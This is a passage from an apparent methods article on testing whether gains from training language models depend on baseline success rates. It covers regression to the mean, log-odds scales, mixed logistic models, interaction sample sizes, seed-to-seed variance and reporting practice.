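| High | 87.5% | 80% | 83% | 90% |

The next table calculates the gain in four ways. The naive gain uses the sorting rollouts as the baseline.

| Group | Naive gain | Gain over separate baseline | Gain over control | Gain over control in log-odds |
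|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26.5 | 19 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 18 | 18 | 14 | 0.59 |
| High | 2.5 | 10 | 7 | 0.61 |
| Low minus high | 24 | 9 | 6 | −0.01 |

In the naive analysis, the low group gains 24 points more than the high group. Regression to the mean accounts for 15 of those points, which disappear when the developer uses the separate baseline. Another 3 disappear when the developer compares against the control, because neutral training also helped the low group more (6 points against 3). The remaining 6 come from the scale, since the three groups improved almost equally in log-odds.

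Those last 6 points still matter to a developer who counts completed tasks, but they are not evidence that the model learned more from a low start.

With one trained copy, one control and 8 rollouts per prompt, noise from the rollouts alone would give the final difference of −0.01 a standard error of about 0.1. Variation between training runs would add to that.

### A logistic model with varying effects

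Sorting prompts into three groups discards information, because a prompt with no successes counts the same as one with two. A logistic model can use every rollout. Let aᵢ be the original model's log-odds of success on prompt i, and ā the average of aᵢ over all prompts. For copy r of the model after training,

log-odds of success = cᵢ + eᵣ + Tᵣ × [β + λ(aᵢ − ā) + dᵢ].

- cᵢ is the log-odds of success on prompt i after neutral training.
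- eᵣ is the amount by which copy r is better or worse than similar copies through chance in its training.
- Tᵣ is 1 for a copy trained on the data under study and 0 for a control.
- β is the average effect of the training, beyond that of neutral training.
- λ is the change in the effect for each extra unit of starting log-odds.
- dᵢ is the rest of the variation in the effect, which has no linear relationship with starting ability.

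Suppose β is 0.6 and λ is −0.1. Training then adds an average of 0.8 to the log-odds for prompts that start 2 below the mean, and 0.4 for those that start 2 above it. If λ is zero, training may still help some prompts far more than others, but the starting level does not predict which ones. So λ, rather than the size of β or the spread of dᵢ, shows whether the effect depends on the baseline.

In the worked example, the naive scores imply a λ of about −0.32. After all the corrections it is about zero.

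The calculation from group averages is only approximate, but individual prompts are too noisy to use separately. With 8 rollouts each, about 100 of the 900 prompts would have no successes, so their measured log-odds would be minus infinity. The usual remedy is partial pooling, which treats the model's ability on each prompt as a draw from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the prompts, then pulls each prompt's estimate towards the average, more strongly for prompts with less data. If true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best estimate for a prompt with no successes is 10% after 8 rollouts but 0.8% after 128. *Knowing When to Stop* recommends partial pooling especially when some prompts have many more attempts than others.

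The statistical model also allows for the noise behind regression to the mean, because it treats aᵢ as an unknown quantity that the rollouts measure imperfectly. But this works only if the assumed distribution is roughly right. For example, a normal distribution would fit badly if a tenth of the prompts were impossible for the AI model. Small samples are also a problem. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fitted a related model to a pilot with 20 prompts and warned that its approximate method probably made the intervals too narrow.

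Standard software can fit a simpler version, which uses a prompt's log-odds in the control runs as its starting ability. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) gives the formula for the R package lme4, with test-takers where a developer would have training runs and items where a developer would have prompts:

correct ~ treat + (1 | person) + (treat | item)

The last term gives each prompt its own starting ability and its own effect. λ is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of starting ability.

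### When the baseline stands in for something else

A nonzero λ does not show that the low start caused the larger effect. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of model to 24 drug trials with 5,313 patients and 17 symptoms. The drugs reduced the most common symptoms most, with a correlation of about −0.5 between how common a symptom was and the drugs' effect on it. The correlation almost vanished when the researchers added a term for six core symptoms, such as depressed mood and guilt, so the pattern had mostly reflected the kind of symptom. Hard prompts may likewise differ from easy ones in subject or format, and a developer should add terms for such differences before attributing the effect to the baseline.

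The same study shows that ignoring variation between items can exaggerate precision. When the researchers let the effect vary by symptom, the standard error of the average effect rose from 0.027 to 0.052, as if they had lost about three quarters of their data. The larger error is the right one for a claim about depression in general, because the smaller one covers only these 17 symptoms. A developer likewise has to decide whether a claim is about a skill or only about one list of prompts.

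Comparing models by their total scores also cannot show whether the effect of training depends on the model's ability or on the difficulty of the prompts. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2025) prove in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that either can produce the same pattern in total scores. In their trial of a reading programme for second-grade pupils, an apparent link between pupils' earlier ability and the benefit came entirely from differences between test items.

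For example, suppose training adds 1 to the log-odds of success on hard prompts and does nothing for easy ones. A weak model passes 5% of the hard prompts and 50% of the easy ones. A strong model passes 50% and 95%. If the test has equal numbers of each, the weak model's score rises from 27.5% to 31.3% and the strong model's from 72.5% to 84.1%. The log-odds of the total score rise by 0.18 for the weak model and 0.69 for the strong one, even though training had the same effect on every prompt for both. A researcher could see this only from the results for individual prompts.

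### Why differences between effects need more data

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why comparing two effects takes a larger sample than estimating one. Suppose N independent cases have scores with standard deviation σ, and half of them receive the training.

1. The average effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 cases. Its standard error is √(2σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
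2. Now split the cases equally into weak and strong starters. The difference between their effects combines four averages of N/4 cases, so its standard error is √(4σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, which is twice as large.
3. If the difference is half the size of the average effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error.
4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so detecting the difference takes 4² = 16 times as many cases.

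The factor of 16 depends on the third step. Estimating the difference between effects of 25 and 15 points requires 16 times as much data as estimating their average. For effects of 30 and 10 points the factor is 4, and for effects of 40 and 0 points it is 1. For the gains of 13 and 7 points in the worked example, it would be about 11.

A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of training has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference in effect between weak and strong starters that is half as large. When it does find a significant difference, its estimate is on average more than three times the true difference. If researchers mostly publish significant results, published claims that training helps weak starters more are therefore likely to overstate the difference.

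An analysis that uses the baseline needs less data. In Vickers and Altman's example, where baseline and follow-up scores have a correlation of 0.6, a trial needs 85 patients if it compares only follow-up scores, 68 if it compares changes from baseline, and 54 if it adjusts for the baseline with regression.

Comparing groups of prompts within the same training runs can save more. If one copy turns out 3 points better on everything by chance, both groups' scores rise equally and the difference between them is unchanged. Chance variation that affects only the low group remains, so the developer should calculate the low-minus-high difference separately for each pair of trained and control copies, and use the spread across pairs to judge how certain that difference is.

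### How much training runs vary

Drawing more rollouts from one trained copy cannot show how a second copy would have turned out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any of the effects of data and training method that they had been trying to explain. They calculate the number of seeds needed in each arm (the trained copies or the controls) as

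n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect, and the two constants give 90% power at the 5% level. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs 11 seeds per arm and one of 3.2 points needs 40. These numbers are rough, because three runs say little about σ. Even if the scores follow a normal distribution, its true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points.

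*What Broke & Why* (2026) found a similar spread in reinforcement learning, about 5 points, and calculated that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, while detecting a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred. With two arms, 16 seeds each makes 32 runs, which gives 80% power. At the same spread and power, detecting a difference of 2.5 points between two models' gains would take about 500 runs.

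Other settings are much less noisy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1 point for one with 7 billion. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four seeds per arm would be enough to detect a 2-point gain with 80% power. Because the spread varies so much between settings, developers have to measure it in their own.

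Changing only the seed may not capture all the variation between training runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained models on three independent draws of data, with eight seeds for each draw, in three settings. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the draw of data and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. A developer who wants results that generalise to new data should therefore train on several draws as well as several seeds.

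Using only a few seeds can also make the wrong method look best. One of Liang and colleagues' methods for selecting training data led the other selection methods after three seeds, but after twelve its average was 0.38 points below that of ordinary training.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this variation in models that interpret electrical recordings of the brain. They fine-tuned six pre-trained models, and untrained copies of each, on five datasets. They calculated the gain by subtracting the untrained version's final score from the pre-trained version's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging over five seeds, so it measures the benefit of pre-training rather than fine-tuning.

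Of the 30 average gains, 23 were positive, but only 5 of these were more than twice the standard deviation between seeds. One loss was also that large. A single seed could give the wrong sign, as with the model LaBraM on one dataset, where one seed gave a loss of 0.060 but the average over five seeds was a gain of 0.059.

Twice the standard deviation is a strict threshold, equal to about four standard errors of the average with five seeds. Jeon and colleagues describe it as a rule of thumb. Ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero for 7 gains and 2 losses, and 5 of those 9 results remained significant after correction for testing 30 pairs at once. Pre-training may also have helped in many of the unclear cases. If each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, 23 or more out of 30 would be positive only 0.3% of the time. However, the gains share models and datasets, which weakens this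 evidence.

The noise is a bigger obstacle to comparing gains. On a dataset about Alzheimer's disease, LaBraM gained 0.143 and another model, CBraMod, gained 0.010. The difference of 0.133 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.11. A plot of such gains against the models' baselines would mostly show noise.

### A test of headroom outside training

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* compares headroom with the change in accuracy across 2,095 steps in which software replaced one version of a prompt with another. The rank correlation was near zero (0.047, p = 0.053), and the paper concludes that ceiling effects played only a minor part.

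Coupling does not undermine this conclusion. If the researchers calculated both headroom and gain from the same baseline score, noise in that score would push the correlation up, so the true correlation would be below 0.047, and possibly negative.

If all the steps were independent, the estimate's 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.09, which would rule out a strong relationship. But the steps come from at most 55 combinations of dataset and model, and steps within a combination probably resemble one another, which would make the real interval wider.

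A more serious limitation is that the scale's ceiling restricts only improvements, and the steps include harmful rewrites as well as helpful ones. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 97%, so a good rewrite could add only about 3 points. Rewrites that inserted reminders such as "make sure to" had gains 10.3 points lower than other rewrites. If gains and losses roughly balance at every baseline, the average change will be unrelated to headroom even when headroom strongly limits how much a good rewrite can help.

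The study therefore shows that headroom is a poor guide to whether the next rewrite will help, but not how the total gain from optimisation depends on the original prompt's score. To measure that relationship, a researcher would need to compare the first and last versions of the prompt, measure the first one twice, and analyse the results in log-odds as well as points.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge whether a gain depended on the baseline:

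- **The distribution of baselines**, and not only their average, with the number of rollouts that the developer used to sort the prompts and the number used to measure them.
- **Counts at the limits.** This means the number of prompts with no successes and the number with no failures, before and after training. In the worked example, about 200 of the 900 prompts would start at one limit or the other.
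- **Gains in points and in log-odds**, for the trained copies and the controls, with the scale chosen in advance clearly marked.
- **The estimate of λ with its interval**, even when it is close to zero. An interval from −0.02 to 0.02 would nearly rule out a dependence on the baseline, while one from −0.5 to 0.5 would leave the question open.
- **The result of every training run**, and whether the runs differed in their seeds, their data or both.
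- **Losses as well as gains**, with the number of prompts that got worse set beside the number that get worse when the developer simply tests the original model twice.
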